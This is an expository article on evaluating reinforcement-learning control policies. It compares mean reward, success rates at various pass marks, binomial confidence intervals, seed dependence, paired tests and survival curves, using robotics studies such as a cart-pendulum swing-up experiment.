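Training can favor policies that fail early if failure ends the rollout and stops further penalties. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined a simulated pendulum that was penalized for leaving the upright position. Ending rollouts at a tilt of 2 radians created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum to that limit. Penalizing termination, adding a bonus for every surviving step, or converting the penalties into positive rewards reduces the problem.

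In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that keeps a spacecraft at the right angles during descent. A reward equal to minus the squared error would have made early failure attractive, so they used a decaying exponential of the error instead, with a floor of 0.001. But they also subtract a penalty for using thrusters and flaps. The penalty for full yaw thrust is 1, equal to the reward for perfect attitude, so a struggling controller can still receive a negative reward on some steps.

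Safety scores that add up violations over a rollout have a similar weakness. In GS and colleagues' car task, sensor noise raised the PPO policy's task failure rate from 0% to 70.1%, but the share of rollouts over the safety limit fell from 19.5% to 14.6%. If many of the failed rollouts ended early, they had less time to accumulate violations, which would explain the apparent improvement.

### Changes that alter the reward itself

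A change in dynamics can lower the return even when the robot does the same thing. Rewards for walking robots often include a penalty for effort. The reward in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), a paper on a robot with wheeled legs, subtracts small multiples of the squared torque at each leg joint and of joint power. To hold the same pose with every part 1.3 times as heavy, the joints need 1.3 times the torque, so the squared-torque penalty grows by a factor of 1.69. This lowers the return even though the robot keeps its balance, but the extra electricity use may still matter to its owner.

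The best achievable return can also change. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a toy task where a constant drift $c$ moves a point at every step and the reward is the point's position multiplied by $c$. In one dimension, with actions between −1 and 1, the best expected reward at each step is proportional to $|c|+c^2$. This expression equals 2 for a drift of 1 and 6 for a drift of 2, so a perfect policy's return triples when the drift doubles. An imperfect policy could therefore get much worse relative to the optimum and still score higher than before.

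Comparing two policies at the same setting avoids most of this problem, since both face the same penalties. To assess a single policy across several settings, the tester can train a reference policy at each setting and compare its return with that of the tested policy. This takes a lot of extra training, and the reference policy may itself be far from optimal.

### A study in which the best mean came from a policy that never succeeded

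Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, built two controllers for a real cart and pendulum in their laboratory, one to swing the pendulum up from its hanging position and one to balance it at the top. They trained the swing-up controller with TD3, a direct successor of DDPG. According to the *TD3* page of Stable-Baselines3, the software they used, TD3 changes DDPG by taking the lower estimate of two critics, as SAC does, updating the actor less often, and smoothing the critics' targets by adding noise to the actions used to compute them.

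Their first swing-up controller worked in simulation but broke the cart's plastic wheels in about two seconds, because it switched the motor voltage too violently. Xu and Tran then added a filter to smooth the voltage and compared three training cases:

- **Case 0:** They randomised all physical parameters by up to 10%.
- **Case 1:** They randomised three motor parameters by up to 5%: the rotor's inertia, the torque constant and the back-EMF constant, which relates motor speed to the voltage it generates.
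- **Case 2:** They randomised those three and the damping at the pendulum's hinge by up to 10%.

Where they used a curriculum, it widened the ranges gradually from zero, over 100 training episodes in cases 0 and 1 and 500 in case 2. For cases 0 and 2, they also trained one controller without the curriculum and one without randomisation.

They tested each controller in 100 simulated rollouts of 700 steps, or seven seconds, at each of three disturbance levels.

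| Level | Noise in the measured state | Noise in the action | Parameter variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None | 0.01% |
| Moderate | N(0, 0.02) | N(0, 0.01) | 0.05% |
| Severe | N(0, 0.05) | N(0, 0.02) | 0.10% |

Going by the printed values, even the severe test varies the parameters by only a hundredth of the 10% training range, so it tests noise far more than changed dynamics. A rollout counted as a success if, within limits on the cart's position and the speeds, the pendulum came within 15 degrees of upright at least once, even if it didn't stay there.

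Each cell below gives the mean reward, the standard deviation over rollouts in brackets, and the number of successes out of 100.

| Training | Clean | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0, randomisation and curriculum | −1,330.94 (7.50); 100 | −1,475.06 (313.05); 100 | −2,352.85 (306.28); 88 |
| Case 0, randomisation only | −1,454.23 (102.77); 100 | −1,591.69 (211.88); 100 | −2,154.86 (260.92); 0 |
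| Case 0, neither | −1,334.35 (69.90); 100 | −1,576.33 (249.51); 100 | −2,322.22 (308.20); 83 |
| Case 1, randomisation and curriculum | −1,371.05 (5.30); 100 | −1,387.39 (10.70); 100 | −1,746.54 (221.96); 100 |
| Case 2, randomisation and curriculum | −1,328.94 (5.94); 100 | −1,517.15 (319.83); 100 | −2,326.58 (261.05); 88 |
| Case 2, randomisation only | −914.64 (50.42); 0 | −909.84 (50.36); 0 | −911.55 (52.99); 0 |
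| Case 2, neither | −1,341.43 (8.13); 100 | −1,624.75 (344.42); 100 | −2,486.35 (258.75); 82 |

The case 2 controller trained with randomisation but no curriculum had the highest mean reward at every test level, but it never got the pendulum up. In the clean test it averaged −914.64 with 0 successes, while the controller trained with both randomisation and a curriculum averaged −1,328.94 with 100 successes. The failing controller also looked the most robust, because its mean changed by less than 5 points between levels and its standard deviation in the severe test was less than a quarter of the next smallest.

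The reward formula suggests a reason. With cart position $x$, pendulum angle $\alpha$ measured from upright, and voltage $u$, the reward at each step is

$$-0.1\Big(\tfrac{x}{0.25}\Big)^2-0.4\Big(\tfrac{\dot x}{0.25}\Big)^2-10\Big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\pi}\Big)^2-0.1\Big(\tfrac{\dot\alpha}{\pi}\Big)^2-0.01u^2-100B$$

where the dots mark velocities and $B$ is 1 if the cart is more than 0.23 metres from the centre and 0 otherwise. A pendulum that hangs still has $\alpha=\pm\pi$ and costs 10 per step, or 7,000 over a full rollout. A return of −914.64 would pay for only about 91 such steps. For a rollout to last all 700 steps at that price, the pendulum would have to stay within about 65 degrees of upright on average (root mean square) without ever meeting the success condition. That is hard to imagine for a pendulum that starts at 180 degrees.

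The most likely explanation is that these rollouts ended early, perhaps when the cart ran off its track. The successful controller needed about two seconds, or 200 steps, to raise the pendulum, and it accumulated a penalty at every step. A controller that ended the rollout in under a second would have accumulated a smaller penalty. This is an inference from the formula. Xu and Tran give no termination rule for the swing-up task, and their description of 700-step rollouts suggests that the rollouts ran to full length. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, their earlier paper on the balancing controller, Xu and Tran (2025) did end an episode when the cart or pendulum left its bounds, but that was a different task. The published figures may also be wrong. Case 0 contains a clear error, because the controller trained without a curriculum has 0 successes in the severe test but an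 average time to success of 2.88 seconds.

Xu and Tran tried all the controllers on the real machine, and only the one from case 1 worked. It typically took 15 to 40 seconds to swing the pendulum up and hand it over to the balancing controller. A controller from case 0, trained with randomisation and a curriculum, swung the pendulum for 200 seconds but never got it high enough for the handover. In the clean simulation, the case 1 controller ranked fifth by mean reward among the six that succeeded. Under moderate and severe disturbance it ranked first among those six, and it was the only one to succeed in all 100 severe rollouts. Mean reward was therefore informative once the tester disturbed the simulation and excluded the policy that never succeeded.

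Success rate did not reliably predict hardware results either, since five controllers that succeeded in every clean and moderate rollout failed on the real machine. The study also seems to have trained each controller only once. The two controllers trained with neither technique appear to come from the same setup, yet their mean rewards in the severe rollouts differ by 164 points. In case 0, the controller with both techniques and the controller with neither differ by only 31 points. Xu and Tran call the hardware tests a limited campaign but conclude that cumulative reward alone is not enough to select a controller.

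### The case for mean reward

The training algorithms try to maximise expected return, apart from discounting and SAC's entropy bonus. As Knox and colleagues note, the average return over test rollouts is an unbiased estimate of it. If the rewards correctly express what each outcome is worth, it is reasonable to call policies A and B equal. A company that earns 1,000 for each delivery and loses nothing when one fails would make the same money on average with B as with a policy that reliably earned 800.

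The disagreement is about whether the reward penalises failure by the right amount. If the reward also subtracts 4,000 for repairs after each fall, policy B's mean drops from 800 to 0, and the mean easily separates the two policies. Knox and colleagues checked the crash penalties in nine reward functions for driving by calculating how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of a parked car. Even under the strictest function, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would still have had a higher expected return than staying parked.

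Raising the failure penalty during training can backfire, because the algorithm may learn that not moving is the safest choice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it as the policy improves. A frozen policy no longer learns, so a tester can set a realistic penalty for failure, as long as they score every policy with the same formula.

Mean reward can also show a decline in performance that doesn't change the success rate. Between the clean and severe tests, the mean reward of Xu and Tran's case 1 controller fell from −1,371 to −1,747, but the controller still brought the pendulum up every time, so its success rate stayed at 100%. The lower reward could be an early warning of failures under stronger disturbances.

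A controller can succeed more often than another and still be less precise. Fabisch and colleagues tested their controllers on 100 combinations of mass, inertia and flap response. Those that relied entirely on reinforcement learning completed 98% to 100% of the descents, with a median error of 0.10 to 0.12 degrees in the angle of attack, the main angle they wanted to control. Hybrids that added a learned correction to a conventional controller completed 93% or 94%, but with a median error of 0.05 to 0.07 degrees.

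A tester can keep both kinds of information by reporting $p$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_F$ separately. Readers can still calculate the mean from these three numbers, which they couldn't recover from the mean alone. Separating successes from failures requires a pass mark, and the choice can greatly affect the success rate. For example, policy A's success rate falls from 100% to 0% when the pass mark rises from 700 to 900.

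## Success rate: defining it, estimating it and comparing it

A success test is a rule $\sigma$ that takes the full record of a rollout, $\tau$, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The rule can require a physical outcome, such as a robot walking 20 metres, or a minimum return. The success rate is $p=\Pr[\sigma(\tau)=1]$, the probability of a pass when starting states and physical parameters vary as they do during testing. A tester who counts $k$ passes in $n$ rollouts estimates $p$ as $\hat p=k/n$.

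### Physical goals and pass marks on return

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of rule in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*. Their method, DORAEMON, trains a policy with SAC and widens the range of simulator parameters as long as the policy succeeds in at least half of its training rollouts, so it needs a definition of success from the start. On six simulated benchmark tasks, they counted a rollout as a success if its return reached a threshold, for example 1,600 for a one-legged hopper and 5,000 for the half cheetah. Each threshold was roughly 80% of the return that a policy trained without randomisation earned at the nominal setting. They used returns because earlier work had tested the two competing methods only on reward.

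DORAEMON uses the success threshold during training, so the threshold also affects the policy. On the hopper, Tiboni and colleagues tried thresholds of 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. Each time, the policy's median return fell to about the threshold, in exchange for a wider range of dynamics.

If success is defined as a return above some threshold, flaws in the reward also affect the success rate. A hopper that earns reward evenly and would reach 2,000 in a full rollout can fall four fifths of the way through and still collect 1,600. In Xu and Tran's clean test, with a threshold of −1,100, almost every rollout of the controller that never raised the pendulum would have counted as a success, and almost every rollout of the six controllers that always raised it would have counted as a failure.

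For a real robot arm that pushes a box, Tiboni and colleagues switched to a physical goal: the box had to end within 3 centimetres of its target. The reward combined the squared distance with a logarithmic term and a penalty for strong accelerations, and they considered it cumbersome to work out which return would correspond to an acceptable push. But a success rate based on a fixed distance limit doesn't reflect how large the misses are. On the real arm, the rival method LSDR succeeded in 14 of 30 rollouts and AutoDR in 8 of 30, yet LSDR left the box 7.4 centimetres from the target on average and AutoDR only 4.2, so some of LSDR's misses were evidently very large. A limit of 5 centimetres might have reversed the ranking by success rate.

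Other details of how a physical goal is defined also affect the success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes one benchmark that counts a pick as successful as soon as the cube is 20 centimetres up and another that requires the final condition to hold for a set time. One of the surveyed papers scores every method under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate of the same rollouts can differ by nearly twenty points between them. Simulator faults can also make failures count as successes. In one simulated grasping task, an object could get entangled in the model of the hand and never fall, which raised the success rate. A tester can catch such cases by watching some of the successful rollouts as well as the failures.

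Policies A and B, the steady and the erratic policy with equal means, show how much can depend on the mark:

| Pass mark on return | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 80% |
| 700 | 100% | 80% |
| 800 | about 50% | 80% |
| 900 | 0% | 80% |

A mark of 700 favours A and a mark of 900 favours B, although the rollouts are the same. Unless the task dictates one mark, the tester should report the success rate at several, or plot it for all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends curves of this kind, called performance profiles, which plot the fraction of training runs that score above each threshold. For returns $R$ that are never negative, the area under the curve is the mean reward:

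$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\int_0^\infty \Pr[R>m]\,dm$$

Policy A's curve stays at 100% up to about 800 and then drops to zero, while Policy B's stays at 80% up to 1,000. The area under each curve is 800, which is the policy's mean reward, and the curve's shape shows how that reward is distributed across episodes.

If one curve is higher everywhere, changing the threshold cannot reverse the ranking. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) found this pattern when it compared PPO with a method that refines policies by random search. About 50% of the refined runs reached a success rate of 80%, compared with 20% of the PPO runs, and the refined method was also ahead at every other threshold. If two curves cross, as A's and B's do, the tester has to base the threshold on the task and should write it down before running the test.

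### An early benchmark scored by success rate

In 2018, researchers who studied changed dynamics each used their own tasks and scores. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) proposed a common test with six simulated tasks, each with a physical goal or time limit. They preferred success rate to average return because it is easy to interpret and does not depend on reward shaping. For example, two software packages could both offer a half-cheetah task but reward it differently, and users would find the differences only by reading the code. A heavier torso also changes the energy penalty, and therefore the return, but the goal of travelling 20 metres stays the same.

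Every task came in three versions. The fixed version kept the physical parameters at their defaults. The random version redrew two or three of them at every reset, uniformly from a box around the defaults. The extreme version drew them from intervals on either side of that box. For the hopper, the values were:

| Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 and 0.90–1.10 |
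| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 and 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 and 1.1–1.4 |

With three parameters, the extreme version consists of eight small boxes, one at each corner of the random box, so every extreme test puts all three parameters outside their random ranges. The extreme version doesn't cover the milder case in which only one parameter is outside its range.

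Packer and colleagues trained policies on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested each policy on all three versions, with 1,000 episodes per test. They condensed the nine resulting success rates into three scores:

- **Default:** the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version.
- **Interpolation:** the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
- **Extrapolation:** the geometric mean of the success rates for fixed training with random testing, fixed training with extreme testing, and random training with extreme testing.

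The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so one very low rate pulls it down sharply. Rates of 90%, 90% and 1% have an ordinary average of about 60% but a geometric mean of about 20%, and a single zero makes the score zero. Two of the three rates come from policies trained without randomisation, so the extrapolation score is a weak measure of how far randomised training generalises beyond its own range.

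For PPO with a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier steps, the scores in per cent, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | Goal | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | Balance for at least 195 of 200 steps | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.20 |
| Mountain car | Reach the hilltop within 110 steps | 99.96 | 84.12 | 90.21 |
| Acrobot | Swing the tip of a two-link arm to a set height within 80 steps | 87.20 | 72.78 | 64.93 |
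| Pendulum | Stay within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps | 0.00 | 31.80 | 0.00 |
| Half cheetah | Walk 20 metres | 96.62 | 95.02 | 38.51 |
| Hopper | Walk 20 metres | 85.54 | 39.68 | 10.36 |
| Average | | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |

Brittleness is clearest on the hopper. PPO succeeded in 86% of rollouts on the fixed version, but the extrapolation score was 10%. Even policies trained on the random version succeeded in only 40% of rollouts within that random range.

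An average over tasks can hide failures, just as an average over rollouts can. The default score of 78.22% combines an average of 93.9% on five tasks with complete failure on the pendulum. A2C, another algorithm in the study, had almost the same default average, 78.14%, but it succeeded every time on the pendulum and only 15% of the time on the hopper. Anyone choosing between the two for a particular robot would need the success rate on each task.

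A task outside the training range isn't always harder. On the mountain car, the extrapolation score is higher than the interpolation score. Packer and colleagues traced this to the extreme version, where the car gets a strong push in much of the range, so a trained policy gets up the hill well within 110 steps.

They chose all the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. The drop in success rate from default to extrapolation is therefore partly a result of the design, and it does not measure how often a real robot would meet a setting in which it fails. The choice of ranges does less to determine the differences between algorithms that faced the same test. It also did not guarantee that randomised training would work as well as it did on the cart pole and half cheetah.

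The study also included two methods designed for changing dynamics. EPOpt trains on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the policy a memory so it can adapt to the simulator it is in. Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary training generally did better than either. But EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network beat plain PPO on all three averages, scoring 85.40%, 85.15% and 59.26%.

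### How precise a success rate is

When one policy faces $n$ independently drawn test cases, chance alone gives the estimated success rate a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

One of Xu and Tran's controllers succeeded in 88 of 100 severe rollouts. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the usual textbook 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, is 81.6% to 94.4%. For 100 successes out of 100, the same formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the policy's true success rate is known to be 100%.

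Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook interval is unreliable far more often than textbooks admit. For small samples they recommend two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. It consists of all the true rates that a standard test would not reject, given the observed count, and as NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, points out, it never produces an impossible negative limit. For 88 of 100 it runs from 80% to 93%. For another of Xu and Tran's controllers, with 83 successes, it runs from 74% to 89%. The two intervals overlap so much that the five-point gap is no evidence that one controller is better.

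For very few failures, NIST gives an exact method based on the binomial distribution. If all $n$ rollouts succeed, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval is the success rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$p_L^{\,n}=0.025$$

With $n=100$ this gives $p_L=0.964$. A policy that fails in 3.6% of rollouts therefore has a one-in-forty chance of scoring 100 out of 100. A perfect score in ten rollouts is much weaker evidence of a high success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the Wilson interval for every possible score out of ten, and the interval for 10 of 10 starts at 72%. Ten is the most common number of trials per condition in the robot-hand papers that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counted.

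Rare failures need far more rollouts. If a policy fails once in 1,000 rollouts on average, the probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ rollouts is $1-0.999^n$:

| Rollouts | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

If a policy fails in one of every 1,000 rollouts on average, a test of 100 rollouts would usually show no failures. Measuring the failure rate takes more rollouts than observing a single failure. In 10,000 rollouts, the tester would expect ten failures, and chance would typically move that count by about three in either direction.

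Comparing two success rates takes more trials than estimating one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. That many trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

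### Why five seeds with 100 rollouts each are not 500 trials

All of these calculations assume independent rollouts. If an experimenter trains five policies with different seeds and runs each 100 times, rollouts of the same policy share that policy's strengths and weaknesses.

This effect was strong in Packer and colleagues' study, where EPOpt with PPO averaged 58.62% success on the fixed hopper, with a standard deviation of 47.51 points over five runs. That is close to the largest spread that five percentages with this mean can have, so some runs must have succeeded almost every time and others almost never. The 5,000 test episodes therefore contained only about five independent pieces of information about whether training works. Treating all the episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too small.

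With $m$ policies, $n$ rollouts of each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the outcomes of two rollouts of the same policy, the data are as informative about the training method as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent rollouts. For five seeds, 100 rollouts each and $\rho=0.1$, the formula gives 46. Increasing the test to 1,000 rollouts per seed raises the result only to 50, because the new rollouts come from the same five policies.

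A simple remedy is to calculate one success rate per seed and treat those rates as the data. For example, five hypothetical policies, one per seed, with success rates of 95%, 90%, 88%, 82% and 70% average 85%. Their standard deviation is 9.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of 73% to 97% using the multiplier for five values, 2.78. Treating the 500 rollouts as independent would give 82% to 88%. The wider interval assumes that success rates are roughly normally distributed across seeds, which is hard to check with five seeds.

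When each seed either works or doesn't, it makes more sense to count the seeds that work. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds and counted a seed as successful if it learned to reach a certain stage of the task in most evaluation episodes. All 50 succeeded, so the Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed was 92.9% to 100%. If only five seeds had been trained and all had succeeded, the interval would start at 57%.

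Few studies have the compute for 50 training runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained 20 seeds on each of eight tasks to measure how quickly uncertainty shrinks with more seeds. Averaged over tasks, the 95% interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Using few seeds can also make the variation itself look too small, according to the paper.

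Whether to count seeds or rollouts depends on the claim. An engineer who has already picked one policy and wants to know how often it will fail can treat its 100 rollouts as 100 trials. A claim that SAC is more robust than PPO concerns policies that nobody has trained yet, so the sample size is the number of seeds. In Tiboni and colleagues' simulated pushing test, LSDR succeeded in 37.8% of 10,000 rollouts and AutoDR in 30.5%. If each method's rollouts were 10,000 independent trials, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. But each method had only ten trained policies, and the results table doesn't show how much the success rate varied among them.

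Episodes run in the same test environment are dependent in the same way, so Hamed and colleagues' ten episodes per simulator are not ten independent samples from the range of possible robots.

### Comparing policies on shared test cases

If two policies face the same list of test cases, their results are also related to each other, and here the relation helps. A very heavy robot with weak motors is hard for both policies, and a direct comparison on that robot cancels the shared difficulty. In statistical terms, the variance of a difference is

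$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

so a positive covariance makes the difference more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) measured the relation in an economic simulation, where two policies ran under the same 22 random seeds. The correlations between their results were typically above 0.9. Correlations between robot policies may well be lower, since one policy can fall where the other does not.

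For yes-or-no outcomes, only the cases on which the policies disagree carry information about which is better. Consider policies C and D, with 88 and 80 passes on the same 100 cases. A calculation that ignores the pairing puts the difference at 8 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 18. The paired records could look like either of these:

| | Both pass | Only C passes | Only D passes | Both fail |
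|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 79 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Second possibility | 68 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

If the policies were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 has a probability of about 2%, so the top row is fairly strong evidence for C. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 has a probability of about 22%, so the bottom row is weak evidence, although the success rates are the same in both rows. These probabilities come from the exact form of McNemar's test. According to a calculation in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 points if the policies disagree on 30% of cases.

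Pairing can also support a claim that a policy that uses fewer resources is good enough. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compared robot teams that share little information with teams that share everything, on the same 3,000 new scenarios. A policy counted as sufficient only if the lower confidence bound on the difference in success rate was no worse than −5 percentage points. This is stricter than requiring no significant difference, a result that any test will produce if it uses few enough scenarios.

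Stopping early creates another problem. A tester who checks the result after every few rollouts and stops once the difference looks significant will find false differences far more often than 5% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) developed a test that allows early stopping for yes-or-no outcomes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1. Their test works like a series of bets on the new policy. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of rollouts, multiplies it by

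$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

where $r$ is each policy's score and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, fixed before the pair runs. With $\xi=0.5$, the stake grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, and halves when only the old one does. If the new policy is no better on average, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as the stake reaches 20. On existing robot data, this needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed number.

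When each algorithm is trained with several seeds, test results from the same seed are still dependent, even if the test cases are paired. The tester can run all the policies on the same list of test cases, calculate a success rate for each seed, and compare the algorithms on those rates.

### Margin, time and severity

Success rate ignores differences among passes and among failures. As Snyder and colleagues note, a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score 0%. They recommend grading partial progress, which also distinguishes policies in fewer trials. In one of their comparisons, cited in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing a difference took 80 trials with yes-or-no scores and 18 with continuous ones. However, graded scores share some of the difficulties of a shaped reward, because someone has to decide how much credit to give for half a task. Reporting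 the measured quantity itself, such as the final distance from the target, avoids that decision.

Success rate also doesn't show when a failure happens. A survival curve does, by giving the probability that a rollout lasts longer than each time $t$ without failing. If every rollout runs until it fails or reaches a common time limit, the curve is the share of rollouts still running at each time. In *Inverted Pendulum*, where each step earns a reward of 1, it also shows the success rate at each pass mark. The curve distinguishes a policy that always drops the pole late from one that occasionally drops it at once, even if their mean rewards are equal.

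Some rollouts end for reasons unrelated to failure, such as a software crash or an operator who stops the robot. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the time of failure would have come later than the last observation. The Kaplan–Meier method uses them for as long as they last:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of failures at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ the number of rollouts still running just before it. Take five rollouts in which the pole falls at steps 200 and 600, the software crashes at step 400, and two rollouts reach the limit of 1,000. After the fall at step 200, the estimate is 4/5. The crash leaves it unchanged but reduces the number of rollouts still running to three, so the fall at step 600 brings it to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Counting the crash as a failure would have given 40%, and counting it as a success 60%. The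 method assumes that the censored rollouts were no closer to failure than the rest, which would be wrong if the operator stopped the robot because it had started to wobble.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a learned policy that rode a bicycle robot down a mountain-bike trail, with distance in place of time. The main result, 946 metres of trail at an average of 3.26 metres per second, combines six successful runs out of 79. The survival curves include all 79 runs and mark the two that ended without a fall. On the first day of testing, half of the runs on the upper, harder part of the trail had ended by 25 metres. On the second day, when new leaves and flowers had changed how the trail looked, half of the runs on the lower part had also ended by 25 metres.

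Survival curves can also show time to success. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, plots the share of placements completed against time and treats unfinished attempts as censored. If some attempts would never succeed, the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the rate of hard failures. A slow policy and an unreliable one can have the same success rate at a given time limit but differently shaped curves.

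Neither kind of curve shows how bad a failure is. A robot that runs out of time needs a restart, while one that falls may need repairs. *DiPLO* (2026), a paper on a humanoid that carries and pushes objects, reports both a task success rate and a survival rate, where survival means that the robot neither fell nor dropped the object. A finer scale could separate timeouts, dropped objects, soft falls and hard falls. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a humanoid to fall with less damage and measured the impact force, which could set the boundary between soft and hard falls.

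Jenelten and colleagues classified failures by cause instead. In 67 analysed runs, the bicycle robot left the track in 23, skidded in 20, hit a narrow obstacle in 14 and misread the terrain ahead in 10. Both cause and severity are worth recording, because engineers can use the cause to decide what to repair and the severity to decide whether to run the robot at all.

Each class needs its own interval, and the most serious class usually has the fewest cases. If a policy passes 950 of 1,000 rollouts and the other 50 are all timeouts, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 93.5% to 96.2%. There were no hard falls, but the upper limit of the exact interval for their rate is still 0.37%, or about one in 270 rollouts.

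## Reward spread: what it measures and when it misleads

A result such as "800 ± 100" is hard to interpret without knowing what varied. Xu and Tran gave standard deviations over rollouts of one controller, Hamed and colleagues' box plots showed variation over test environments, and Packer and colleagues gave standard deviations over training runs. If one policy's returns vary in a single simulator, the policy is unreliable there. If they vary between simulators, the engineer can look for the masses or friction values that lower the returns. Variation between training seeds is often the easiest to deal with, because the engineer can train several policies and keep a good one.

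### Splitting the variance into its sources

Suppose an engineer trains two policies with different seeds and runs each on a light and a heavy version of the same robot, with these mean returns:

| | Light robot | Heavy robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 900 | 800 | 850 |
| Second policy | 900 | 200 | 550 |
| Average | 900 | 500 | 700 |

Starting states also vary, so individual rollouts in each of the four combinations have a standard deviation of 200. If the engineer pools equal numbers of rollouts from all four, the total variance is

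$$\underbrace{150^2}_{\text{seed}}+\underbrace{200^2}_{\text{environment}}+\underbrace{150^2}_{\text{seed}\times\text{environment}}+\underbrace{200^2}_{\text{rollout}}=125{,}000$$

The seed term comes from the two policies' averages, which are 150 above and below the overall average of 700. The environment term comes from the two robots' averages, which are 200 above and below it. The third term arises because extra weight lowers the second policy's reward much more than the first's. Each combination is 150 away from the value expected from the row and column averages alone.

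The total standard deviation is about 354, but neither policy has that spread. Across both robots, the standard deviation of returns is $\sqrt{50^2+200^2}=206$ for the first policy and $\sqrt{350^2+200^2}=403$ for the second.

Suppose the engineer averages ten episodes on each robot before plotting, as Hamed and colleagues did in each of their test environments. This divides the rollout variance by ten, so the first policy's spread falls from 206 to $\sqrt{50^2+200^2/10}=81$, although its individual rollouts vary as much as before. Averaging can also hide failures. Policy B returns 1,000 in 80% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 400, but the standard deviation of its ten-episode averages is only 126. A plot of those averages would almost never contain a zero, because all ten episodes would have to fail. A tester who saves every return can plot both the averages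 and the individual rollouts.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured all four terms on a task where agents trained with A2C had to find a red ball on a small grid. Reveron-Fonseca trained one type of agent, a network without memory, with 30 different seeds. Each trained agent played 64 test maps three times, with different random draws of the actions each time. Each episode scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

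| Source | Variance of a single episode | Variance between agents' scores, with one episode on each map |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | None, since all agents share the maps |
| Seed and map in combination | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Random actions | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |

The training seed accounts for about 1% of the variance of single episodes but more than half of the variance between the 64-episode scores. For a claim about new maps, the variance between maps, divided by 64, has to be added back. That term alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points, however many seeds the experimenter trains.

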